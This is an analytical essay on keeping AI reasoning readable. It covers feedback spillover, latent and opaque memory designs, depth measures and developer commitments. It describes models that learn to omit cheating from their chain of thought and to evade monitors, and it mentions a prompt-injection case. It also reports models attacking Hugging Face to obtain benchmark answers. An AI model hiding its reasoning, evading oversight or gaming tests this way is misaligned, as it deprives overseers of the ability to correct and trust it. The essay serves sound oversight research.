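Some developers avoid grading the chain of thought so that training won't teach the model to hide things there. Training on final answers can still affect it, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* explains. It describes two routes, together called "feedback spillover":

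- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that the model learns in its answers can carry over to its reasoning.
- What a model writes in its reasoning tends to turn up in its answer. If training penalises answers that mention something, it also makes the chains of thought that lead to such answers less common.

A developer might penalise a model when its answers mention cheating. The model can then keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its chain of thought. Its reasoning would still be in good English but would leave out what the reader most needs to know. *A Concrete Roadmap* says it is unclear whether such pressure could also lead a model to encode its reasoning.

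This makes polite, tidy reasoning harder to interpret. The model may have learned that style from training on its answers, even if its developer never graded the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that chains of thought may drift away from natural language. Spillover can also make the reasoning less complete without any visible drift.

### What holds the language in place

RL starts with a model that has already learned human language from trillions of words. To replace English with a better code, the model would have to learn both to write the code and to read it. Using a word with a new meaning brings no extra reward until later forward passes interpret it in the same way. Small changes to existing language are much easier to learn.

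*The Unintelligibility is Ours* makes a similar point about people. Mathematicians invented notation for calculus, but they added it to the languages they already had. The essay also argues that English has room for much denser reasoning, since good essayists say far more in a sentence than current models do when they reason. Models could therefore become much more concise before they gained much by leaving English.

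von Recum and colleagues found some evidence that models share a common language. They interrupted a chain of thought from DeepSeek's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave it to QwQ-32B to finish. QwQ got the right answer in about 97% of cases. It could have ignored the earlier text and started again, so this doesn't prove that it understood everything, but a foreign chain of thought clearly didn't confuse it.

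Developers can also push a model back towards readable text. DeepSeek's reward for consistent language did this at a small cost in performance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a more general method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through training. They trained each model to increase the mutual information between its chain of thought and its output, a measure of how much the first reveals about the second:

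I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. If the chain would fit any output equally well, the two are equal and I is zero. The method restored most or all of what monitors had lost, and also helped with models whose reasoning hadn't deteriorated.

A private code could score just as well on this measure, because the formula doesn't require people to understand C. But the monitors did better in practice, presumably because the models still wrote mostly in ordinary language. Anwar and colleagues deliberately gave their models the problem, so repairing a model like o3, whose words had shifted over a long training run, could be harder.

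Another option is to leave the model unchanged and translate its reasoning. One commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suggested training a second model to rewrite drifted reasoning in plain language. Researchers could check the translation by giving it to the original model and seeing whether the model still solves the problem. This would be easier than translating hidden states, because drifted text is still mostly familiar words in sentences, and a translator can compare how the model uses an odd word in thousands of places.

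## Where will long-running systems keep their memories?

A readable chain of thought only covers the work that fits in one context window. A system that runs longer needs another way to carry its results forward, which need not be text. A model could reason in plain English but store what it learns as changes to its weights, or it could reason in hidden states, as Coconut does, and save its conclusions in a text file. Roger's forecasting question covers memories as well as thoughts.

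### Notes, summaries and searches

Claude can keep notes in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can read, write, rename and delete files. The customer's own program carries out each operation and returns the result as text, so the customer can read everything in the directory. A standing instruction tells Claude to check the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context window could be reset at any moment. For software projects that last several sessions, Anthropic recommends that Claude write a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session, then read both at the start of each later session and update the log before the session ends.

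Claude also writes text summaries, which the server can use to replace the older part of a long conversation, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Claude's default instructions are to include anything that would help it continue, such as the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned. AWS's *Compaction* reproduces these instructions for customers who use Claude through Amazon. Developers can also delete old tool results and old reasoning without summarising them, as Anthropic's *Context editing* explains.

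Google's programming agent Antigravity saves Knowledge Items. According to Google's *Knowledge*, each has a title, a summary and a collection of material such as documentation, code examples or the user's instructions.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has several kinds of memory. One is a folder of files on the user's computer that contains summaries, lasting entries and supporting evidence from past sessions, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Users can inspect the files, and the feature is off by default. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced another kind. Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for a requirement or a test result that the notes left out.

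Models also need these memories less often as they get better at using long context windows. On a test with eight similar items hidden in a text of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Encrypted summaries and messages

One part of OpenAI's system is harder to classify. Codex used to summarise a full context window in an ordinary message that users could read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, January 2026) explains that Codex now gets an encrypted item from OpenAI's servers instead, which preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. OpenAI's *Compaction* calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

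This could mean that OpenAI saves internal numbers, but it could equally mean that it saves an encrypted text summary. OpenAI's models write their chains of thought in text, and OpenAI encrypts these in the same way when it passes them through a customer's software. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, uses the phrase "provider-specific representation" for OpenAI's compaction, but also for Anthropic's, which is a text summary.

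Messages between agents have also become harder to read. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since June 2026, Codex has encrypted a main agent's instructions to its subagents. Users saw random characters instead of the task description. When the article appeared, this applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not to the smaller Luna, and OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back to readable messages. OpenAI gave no reason, but it may want to stop competitors from training on the messages or avoid storing customers' text on its servers.

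If the encrypted content is text, OpenAI can still decrypt and monitor it, and the system still remembers in text by any of the definitions so far. But outsiders can't check whether it is text, which makes the forecasting question harder to settle. A company could replace an encrypted summary with saved activations, and its customers would see the same kind of string as before.

### What a summary loses

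A summary leaves things out, and an agent that works for days may summarise its own summaries many times. OpenAI acknowledges that each round can lose details such as why a fix failed. An agent that no longer has that detail may try the same fix again.

Losing instructions can be worse than losing facts. *Control Under Compression* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses a study, CompressAgent, that compressed the rules and tool descriptions that tell an agent what it may do. When the compression was bad, agents silently dropped safety policies, stopped calling their tools or called them in the wrong format.

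Keeping the original text and looking up what is needed avoids this. In *Addressable Recall Compaction*, Vaughan describes a method that stores every observation word for word under its own label before shortening the window. The window then stays below a fixed size however long the agent works, and the agent can recover any stored observation exactly. However, storage grows in proportion to the agent's history, and a proof shows that no method with perfect recall can avoid this in the worst case. A memory that can distinguish 2ⁿ possible histories needs at least n bits, whether these encode words or numbers. Opaque memory of a fixed size must therefore lose information too.

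Deleting old material from an agent's context window can improve its performance. When Anthropic tested its memory features on an internal set of long search tasks, deletion improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. Most of the gain thus came from deletion, and adding the tool made the agents only about 8% better than deletion alone (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). In a separate web search test with 100 turns, deletion reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the window.

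Carrying reasoning forward can also save tokens. Bold Data's *GPT-6 Astra* cites a comparison by ARC Prize, in which one setup preserved Astra's reasoning state between requests and used compaction for long conversations. In the 167 cases that both setups solved, this one used 49% fewer tokens than the standard setup. ARC Prize could not read the reasoning state, but it may well have been an encrypted chain of thought. If so, the result shows the value of keeping reasoning but gives no evidence for storing it as numbers instead of text.

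### Saving the cache

The most direct form of opaque memory is a saved attention cache. When an agent finishes reading a codebase, the software could save all the cache's keys and values to disk and load them the next day. The model would then continue as if it had just read the code, without rereading it or relying on a summary that loses detail.

The obstacle to storing memories as keys and values is their size. Suppose a model has 100 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. If each key or value consists of 128 16-bit numbers, every token requires 204,800 numbers, or about 0.4 megabytes. The keys and values for a million tokens would take up about 410 gigabytes, while the text itself would take up about 4 megabytes.

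A developer could shrink the cache by training a smaller one to replace it. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts a small set of artificial keys and values until the model answers questions about a document as it would with the whole document in its context window. If 2,000 trained entries could replace those for 100,000 tokens, the file would shrink from 41 gigabytes to 0.8. But the training takes compute for each document, so it is only worthwhile if the model will use that document many times.

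Each kind of cache works with only one model. Another model may have a different number of layers, and even if it doesn't, it has learned to use different keys and values. A text file works with any model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a memory that only one version can use won't be useful for long, unless the developer also keeps the text and rebuilds the memory from it.

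Saving an ordinary cache doesn't by itself allow longer hidden reasoning. Information still only moves up through the model's layers, so the reloaded cache acts like a longer context window. The danger increases if the software stores results from the top layer and later feeds them in at the bottom. The model can then build on those results, store new ones and repeat this indefinitely. Redwood Research calls such a store an opaque memory bank. It considers this concerning, but somewhat less so than Coconut because the loop is slower.

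### Agents that share activations

Agents could exchange the same kind of data. An agent that has read a long report could send its cache to a second agent running the same model, which would then not need to read the report. For 10,000 tokens, the cache in the example above would be 4 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes of text. Sending the cache is manageable between chips in one data centre but impractical over ordinary internet connections. Agents running different models also can't share a cache directly, so a company that assigns simple subtasks to a smaller model would still need text, or a trained translator between the two models.

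Agents could also learn to send each other hidden states as messages. Redwood Research points out that switching to deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research and engineering, but once a company has them, connecting them through opaque states may be very easy.

If 1,000 agents work in parallel for an hour and share activations, their longest chain of steps may be no longer than a single agent's, but together they can do 1,000 times as much computation without writing anything readable. Redwood Research therefore suggests measuring not only depth but also the largest amount of computation done by any group of models that communicate without readable tokens. It recommends that developers who can't avoid deep recurrence at least avoid connecting agents in this way.

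### Running states in Mamba and DeltaNet layers

A saved cache grows with every token. Other designs keep a memory of fixed size and update it as they read. A DeltaNet layer, the kind that Kimi-K3 uses a version of, keeps a table of numbers S. For each token it does the following:

1. It computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does.
2. It looks up what the table currently returns for that key, which is S · k.
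3. It corrects the table by a fraction β of the difference:

S(new) = S + β · (v − S · k) · kᵀ

Suppose the table returns 5 for some key, and the new value is 7. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the layer adds the missing 2, so the table now returns 7. A simpler layer that only added each new value would return 12. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole table slightly at each step, so old entries fade. The memory in Mamba 2, a related design, fades in a similar way.

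The benefit is that the tables stay the same size however much the layer reads. A layer with 64 tables of 128 × 128 numbers stores about a million numbers, as many as the cache in the example above would store per layer after 512 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache would be nearly 2,000 times as large as the tables. But a table with keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 unrelated keys without mixing up their values, so the layer has to overwrite or blur most of what it reads.

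Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, measured how much this matters by training models with 3 billion parameters and asking them to find a pass key hidden in a long text. Every model in the table except the one with full attention combined its long-term memory with attention to a window of the latest 8,000 tokens. The last row shows what share of the text fits in that window.

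| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Window only, no long-term memory | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Mamba 2 | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E (weight updates) | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of text in the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |

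The scores follow the last row almost exactly. These models evidently found the key only when it was still in the window, and their long-term memories contributed nothing. A random key in an unrelated text is an extreme case, since nothing in the text marks it as worth keeping. But agents depend on such details, including file paths, error codes and the exact wording of a requirement, so an agent with a compressed memory would have good reason to keep a text record as well.

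Developers can reduce the problem by mixing layer types, as in the Qwen model mentioned earlier, where a quarter of the layers can still look things up directly. But Tandon and colleagues tested only one such mixed design, with five window layers for every full-attention layer, and it found the key just 21% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

Running states are hard to read, but as long as the text survives, they don't hide very long chains of reasoning, because a computer could also calculate the states from the earlier tokens in parallel. If the software deleted the text and kept only the state, people could no longer read what the model had processed, even though the number of sequential steps needed to compute the state would be the same.

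### Learning while reading

Tandon and colleagues went further and stored the memory in the model's ordinary weights. Their method, TTT-E2E, is a form of test-time training, in which the model keeps learning while people use it.

The paper explains the idea with a model that has no attention and sees only the latest token. The model reads token 1 and predicts token 2. When token 2 arrives, the software measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The model can no longer see token 1, but the adjusted weights contain some information about it, which can help predict token 3.

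The full method restores attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and updates the weights once per batch of 1,000 tokens. If ℓ(t) is the penalty for the prediction at position t, b is the batch size and η sets the size of the update, then

W(new) = W − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(t)

where the sum runs over the batch and ∇ℓ(t) is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. Only the small neural networks in the last quarter of the layers change. Updating more layers cost more compute and brought little benefit, while updating very few left too little room for the memory.

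An ordinary pretrained model isn't good at learning this way, and in the small example the updates barely helped such a model. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights to make the updates work better. For each training text, they ran the whole process of reading and updating, measured the errors along the way, and then adjusted the starting weights by sending corrections backwards through the updates themselves.

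At 3 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention, and it kept this advantage from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind in longer texts. It also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But its prediction advantage came mostly from the early part of each text and was present even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights are better at the present batch because they don't have to suit the whole text. The lead over full attention therefore isn't evidence of a better memory, though the updates clearly matter, since a model with only the window does much worse on long texts.

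There are several obstacles to using this in a leading model:

- Training took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. Tandon and colleagues think that a faster implementation, or starting from a finished transformer, would reduce this cost.
- New learning can damage old knowledge. They added a second, fixed network to each layer that changes, to protect what the model had learned in pretraining.
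- They didn't test the method on instructions, reinforcement learning or long chains of thought. The longest text they had a model write was 8,000 tokens, which another language model judged to be somewhat more predictable than the ordinary transformer's.

Serving many users is another obstacle, because each conversation would need its own copy of the weights that change during use. In a version with 760 million parameters, 88 million weights changed, or nearly 12%. In the earlier example of a model with 320 billion weights, the same share would be 37 billion, which would take up 74 gigabytes per conversation. An ordinary cache at 0.4 megabytes per token reaches that size after about 180,000 tokens. Private weights would therefore take far more memory than a cache for a short chat, but could take less for an agent that reads millions of tokens.

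The weights could also carry hidden reasoning. In a 100-layer model, each update would send information from the top layer back through 25 layers, and the next batch would carry it up through the same 25. At four heavy operations per layer, that is 200 operations per update. A 128,000-token task has 128 updates, so the chain would be 25,600 operations long. That is more than the stricter limit of 10,000 but less than Roger's limit of 100,000. The chain for a million-token task would exceed both.

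### Would continual learning make memory opaque?

TTT-E2E starts from the same weights for each new text. Continual learning means keeping what the model learned for later tasks, as people do. Some people expect this to end the era of readable AI even if nobody builds a model that reasons in hidden states. Their argument has three steps:

1. An AI system that can replace human researchers must be able to learn on the job over weeks and months.
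2. Text notes can't provide this, so the learning will almost certainly take place in the weights or some other unreadable store.
3. The system therefore carries information through long stretches of work in a form that people can't read, which is the same problem that latent reasoning creates.

The second step is the weakest. Agents already learn from notes across sessions, and they can search old context windows for details missing from the notes. But notes may not be enough for skills. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to a student who has forgotten the words of a first machine learning lecture but kept the intuition. A programmer who has spent a year on one codebase can often tell where a bug will be without being able to explain why, and it isn't clear that any notes would give a new colleague the same ability.

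If the learning takes place in the weights, developers would have to choose between one set of weights for everyone and a separate set for each customer. Shared weights are cheap to serve, but one customer's secrets could end up in another's answers. Separate weights avoid this but multiply the storage needed. In both cases, the model has to learn new things without losing old ones, which is the problem most research on continual learning has focused on. A developer would also have to redo the learning for each new model, which is another reason to keep the text the old model learned from.

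There is also a good reply to the third step, which is that learning new facts doesn't add layers to a model. If a plan to get around safeguards is too long to work out in one forward pass, the model still has to write down the steps, whether it learned the relevant facts in pretraining or more recently. The exception would be a model that found a finished plan and memorised it, since it could follow the plan without working it out.

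Weight updates might preserve conclusions as well as facts. Today's models lose the results of unwritten thinking when the context window ends, unless they write them down. Suppose a model reaches conclusion A in one forward pass without writing it down, and an update then stores A in the model's weights. In a later task, the model could go from A to B in a single pass, and another update could store B. After 100 such updates, it might have followed a chain of 100 passes that appears in no transcript. Someone who read all its chains of thought would see work that depended on this earlier thinking, but not the thinking itself.

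Whether this could happen depends on how the updates work. Ordinary training on saved transcripts rewards a model for predicting their words, so it has no particular tendency to store conclusions that never affected those words. Such conclusions might be stored by accident, but probably too unreliably to support a chain of 100 steps. TTT-E2E is more worrying, because its training directly rewards updates that store whatever will be useful later. If a developer combined it with reinforcement learning on long tasks, the useful information might include unwritten plans.

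How often the model is updated also matters. If a model has 400 heavy operations per pass and a chain gains one pass per update, daily updates would take 250 days to bring the chain to Roger's limit. With an update every 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach that limit within one long task. So nightly training on readable transcripts would preserve most of the value of the chain of thought, but constant updates during a task could remove much of it.

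### How NLS depth counts memory

Redwood Research worked out how most of these memories affect NLS depth, its measure of unreadable serial computation:

| Memory | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Text notes, text summaries and text messages between agents | None |
| Mamba and DeltaNet states | Moderate increase |
| Stored activations that the model reads and writes | Grows with the longest chain of stored states |
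| Agents that exchange opaque states | Grows with the longest chain across agents |
| Training between tasks, including on data from use | None |
| Weight updates during a task | Large increase by default |

The difference between the last two rows follows from what Redwood Research counts as part of the AI system. Redwood treats a company's overnight training of its model as an outside process acting on the system, but counts weight updates as part of the model's reasoning if they happen many times while it works on one answer. The same rule covers models that change their own weights. It allows a model to write code that trains its successor or finds a useful adjustment to its activations, because people can read the code. But if the software turned the model's activations directly into new weights, there would be no readable step.

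Redwood Research is fairly satisfied with how it treats updates during a task, but sees room for debate. It worries that, with suitable weights, an update could carry everything in the top layer back to the first layer, which is hard to rule out for any given method. But in the simplest kind of test-time training, the model isn't trained to use the updates as a channel. Redwood thinks a reasonable definition could exempt that kind, even when the model trains on its own writing. It would not exempt TTT-E2E, whose training sends corrections back through many updates in a row.

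Redwood Research is also unsure whether to count slow loops, in which a system updates opaque memories once a day or once a week. A definition meant only to catch fast hidden reasoning could ignore them. Redwood prefers to count them because it finds it alarming, at any speed, for a model to be trained to store and retrieve information that people can't understand. But it gives overnight training a depth of zero, so a company could move its agents' long-term memory from text files into the weights without changing the depth it reports.

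## What would keep developers using readable text?

Developers haven't yet had to give up much to keep text, because it has been the cheaper way to train a capable model. If a latent design ever works clearly better, they will have to decide whether readable reasoning is worth the weaker performance.

### How large a gain would they turn down?

Developers have said very little about what would keep them using readable text. The closest thing to an answer is a 2026 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would "slightly" increase a model's capability but make its chain of thought much harder to read. The brief does not quantify "slightly", and it adds that other considerations may override the advice.

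One way to judge the size of a gain is to convert it into time. Suppose ordinary progress makes training three times as efficient every year. A design that multiplies efficiency by g is then worth

log(g) / log(3) years of progress

In the *SMELT* experiments, running some layers twice saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute, which at this rate equals between three weeks and two months of progress. A company could give that up and stay competitive. A design that made training ten times as efficient would equal 25 months of progress, and a company would be very unlikely to give that up if its rivals didn't.

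There is some evidence that companies will accept a small loss in performance or efficiency to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to keep its model reasoning in one language. OpenAI has put the compute cost of monitoring its own systems at 20%, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). That figure covers monitoring rather than the use of readable text, but much of the spending would be wasted if the reasoning became unreadable.

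Astra is weaker evidence. Extra loops seem to bring little after the first few, so outsiders can't tell whether limiting them cost OpenAI anything.

### What readable reasoning is worth to a company

Readable reasoning helps engineers find faults. An agent may fail a test because of a bug in the software around it, or pass because it has memorised the answers. The score alone doesn't reveal either problem, but Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can often notice both by reading the chain of thought. They also cite cases of prompt injection, in which agents followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or document. One such agent wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which would show a bank using the agent why the transfer happened.

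Readable text also helps people investigate accidents. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that the aim was to get the answers to a benchmark test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. A company that sells agents to businesses will sometimes have to explain what an agent did, which would be hard to do from a list of hidden states.

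Chains of thought are also valuable as training data. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hides them partly to prevent competitors from training their own models on them, which is called distillation. A developer can also use them to train its own next model, even if that model has a different architecture. Hidden states, like saved caches, only work with the model that produced them.

Customers get little direct value from readable reasoning. OpenAI shows them summaries, and a customer who sees only a summary has little reason to care whether the model reasoned in words. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because publication would pressure developers to clean them up. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation either way.

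Customers care about price. Kahn notes that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the most advanced models when Astra came out, and Hashim explains that recurrence is commercially valuable because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The commercial case for text therefore depends mainly on its value to the developer's own engineers and safety staff. That case is good if the alternatives are only slightly cheaper, but probably not if they cost half as much.

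### What developers have promised

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues is the closest the field has come to a common position. The group, which included Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They said a developer might reconsider a new architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought, and should publicly explain any decision to release such a model. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version.

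The paper didn't call for ruling out latent reasoning, and it represents only the views of its individual authors. The Forum's brief, published six months later, goes a little further. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods offer as much insight. But this applies only if "all else" is equal, and a developer would hardly consider latent reasoning unless it offered some advantage.

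OpenAI has the most specific practice. Since its first reasoning model, it has tried not to supervise the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users mainly to protect this practice, since users who saw something objectionable might demand that the company train it away.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on the chain of thought less and less:

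- Reasoning now mixes with communication. An agent may stop halfway through a task to message a person or another agent, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down.

None of these involves a switch to latent reasoning, so a promise about architecture wouldn't fix them. The rule against supervision restricts only what OpenAI rewards in training, so OpenAI could follow it fully and still build a model that thinks in hidden states.

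OpenAI makes a broader promise in GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo points out that the card doesn't explain how the company might define that limit. OpenAI also allows itself to go past the limit if it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Without a number, nobody outside the company can check whether Astra, which evaded monitors better in some tests, is still within the limit.

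Anthropic's position is less clear. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which the company mistakenly applied training pressure to the chain of thought. Redwood adds that preserving readable reasoning wasn't a top priority because Anthropic's risk report didn't rely on it much.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gives chain-of-thought monitoring more weight in a personal proposal, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. He argues that the most important safety argument in companies' risk reports is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that this depends heavily on such monitoring. The two accounts may refer to different reports. If Hubinger's description fits Anthropic's current report, the company couldn't switch to latent reasoning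 without finding a new safety argument, which would restrain it more than a general statement of support would.

Google DeepMind has mostly contributed research, such as the measure of opaque serial depth and the study of DiffusionGemma's transparency. The study is roughly what Korbak and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't commit the company to anything in its next model.

No researcher from a Chinese developer co-wrote the position paper, and Z.ai plans even deeper computation in the model after GLM-5.4. But the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can measure how deep those models are without relying on promises.

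### The fear of a race

Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and a latent design would put either one a year ahead if the other didn't adopt it. If both adopt it, neither gains a lead, and both lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. Each may still adopt it for fear that the other will. Much of the harm from an unreadable model would also fall on people outside the company, so even a careful developer is likely to give up readable reasoning for too small a benefit.

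This is why a fairly small change in Astra caused such alarm. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could now increase recurrence massively and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shared the worry about imitators and urged Pachocki to get an industry-wide standard set up.

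Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote on social media that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the reports were true. Hashim describes a similar view, that no company should give up any monitorability for performance. This norm is easy to understand and doesn't need a threshold. But ordinary progress also makes models harder to monitor, as OpenAI's experience shows, and nobody treats every larger model as a violation.

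Pachocki worried instead about a race "kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might abandon it too. Such a race could start even if no company wanted it, and better information could prevent it.

The race may also not go very far, because a company that can't monitor its agents may not dare to give them important work, and may not find customers who will. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the concern is no longer only theoretical. But it only restrains companies that notice the danger in time, and a company whose model behaves well in tests could conclude that it no longer needs to read the model's reasoning.

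### Should a rule cover results or architecture?

Hubinger proposes a rule based on results, in which companies would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have trained or prompted it to do its best. The monitor could read the chain of thought, the model's internal numbers or anything else the company uses in practice.

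The rule is attractive because it leaves open whether text is the only safe option. A developer whose model failed could improve its monitor, or undo whatever had made the reasoning harder to read. People who think latent reasoning can be made safe would have a way to prove it.

A reply to Hubinger argues that companies should also agree not to build neuralese models at all. By the time a model fails the test, the company has spent a lot of money on it, and the company's staff have a strong incentive to argue that the test was unfair. To go back to the old architecture, the company would have to train the model again. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage that researchers have thought of, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

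The reply's most interesting argument is that a new architecture might not make a model much better at unwritten reasoning straight away, but might make that ability grow faster from one model to the next. Suppose a model can do 30-minute tasks without writing out its reasoning. If this horizon doubles every 12 months, it reaches 60 minutes after a year and 4 hours after three years. If it doubles every 8 months, it reaches 85 minutes after a year and more than 11 hours after three. The difference after one year would be very hard to detect, given that one estimate for Astra had an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. After three years it would be obvious, but by then the company might have built everything around the new design.

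Hubinger answers that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it than to stop it on suspicion. That is probably true within a single company when the evidence arrives early. Here the evidence could easily arrive late, so I expect a rule about architecture to work better at first, even though it is cruder. A company can also apply such a rule before training starts.

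### Disclosure

An agreement about architecture only works if companies can check on one another. Redwood Research has proposed reports of opaque depth, which would help them do so. Redwood also wants outside experts to review evidence on monitorability about twice a year and run their own tests. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and disclose roughly how much of its research compute and staff goes into architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. Disclosing this investment could give others years of warning, since a company would probably have to invest heavily before such a design worked at scale.

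Depth figures leave a loophole, because a company could train a latent model and then teach an ordinary text model to imitate its written output. The text model would have a low depth, but Redwood Research warns that it might inherit some of the latent model's dangers, and suggests that companies disclose when they train a model this way.

Companies currently disclose much less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps those monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 doesn't make up for this, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

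Independent evaluators may get better access to AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. Evaluators with this access could learn whether a company was developing a latent model long before it released one.

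### Laws and codes

European rules come closest to requiring information about a model's reasoning. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations and safety measures, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. But a company could supply these samples without keeping any readable reasoning, because a model that reasons in hidden states also has inputs and outputs.

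Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments, including internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and independent assessments of safety practices. A company could meet these commitments with a model that doesn't think in readable text if it found another way to monitor the model.

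The Accord may matter more because it lets companies discuss safety standards. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A pact against latent reasoning could attract the same accusation, because its members would be agreeing not to use a technique that might make their products better or cheaper. The Accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety thinks these could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety.

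The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter go further, arguing in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. Pachocki has also called for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

### Is the chain of thought worth protecting?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks that reading a model's chain of thought is so brittle a technique that any long-term safety strategy built on it will fail, and that efforts to understand models should go far beyond it. Korbak and colleagues had earlier raised a milder version of this concern, that a firm promise to leave the chain of thought alone could rule out better methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

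Other ways of monitoring models are making progress. Anthropic has found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space, that play a special role in the model's deliberate reasoning. Each pattern corresponds to a word, so researchers can see that a concept is active even when the model doesn't write it down. OpenAI is working on monitors with direct access to a model's internal numbers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's results show the need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

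These methods aren't ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that such monitoring had "no good substitute now". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on interpreting models' internals, called it the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

The alternatives may be fragile as well. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and examines several sources of evidence about AI systems, including their behaviour, chains of thought and internal activations. AISI lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warns that interpretable internal representations, like reasoning in text, are a feature of today's systems that may not last. For example, Anthropic found the J-space in a model that had learned from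 human language. A model trained to think in long latent chains might not have patterns that match words so neatly.

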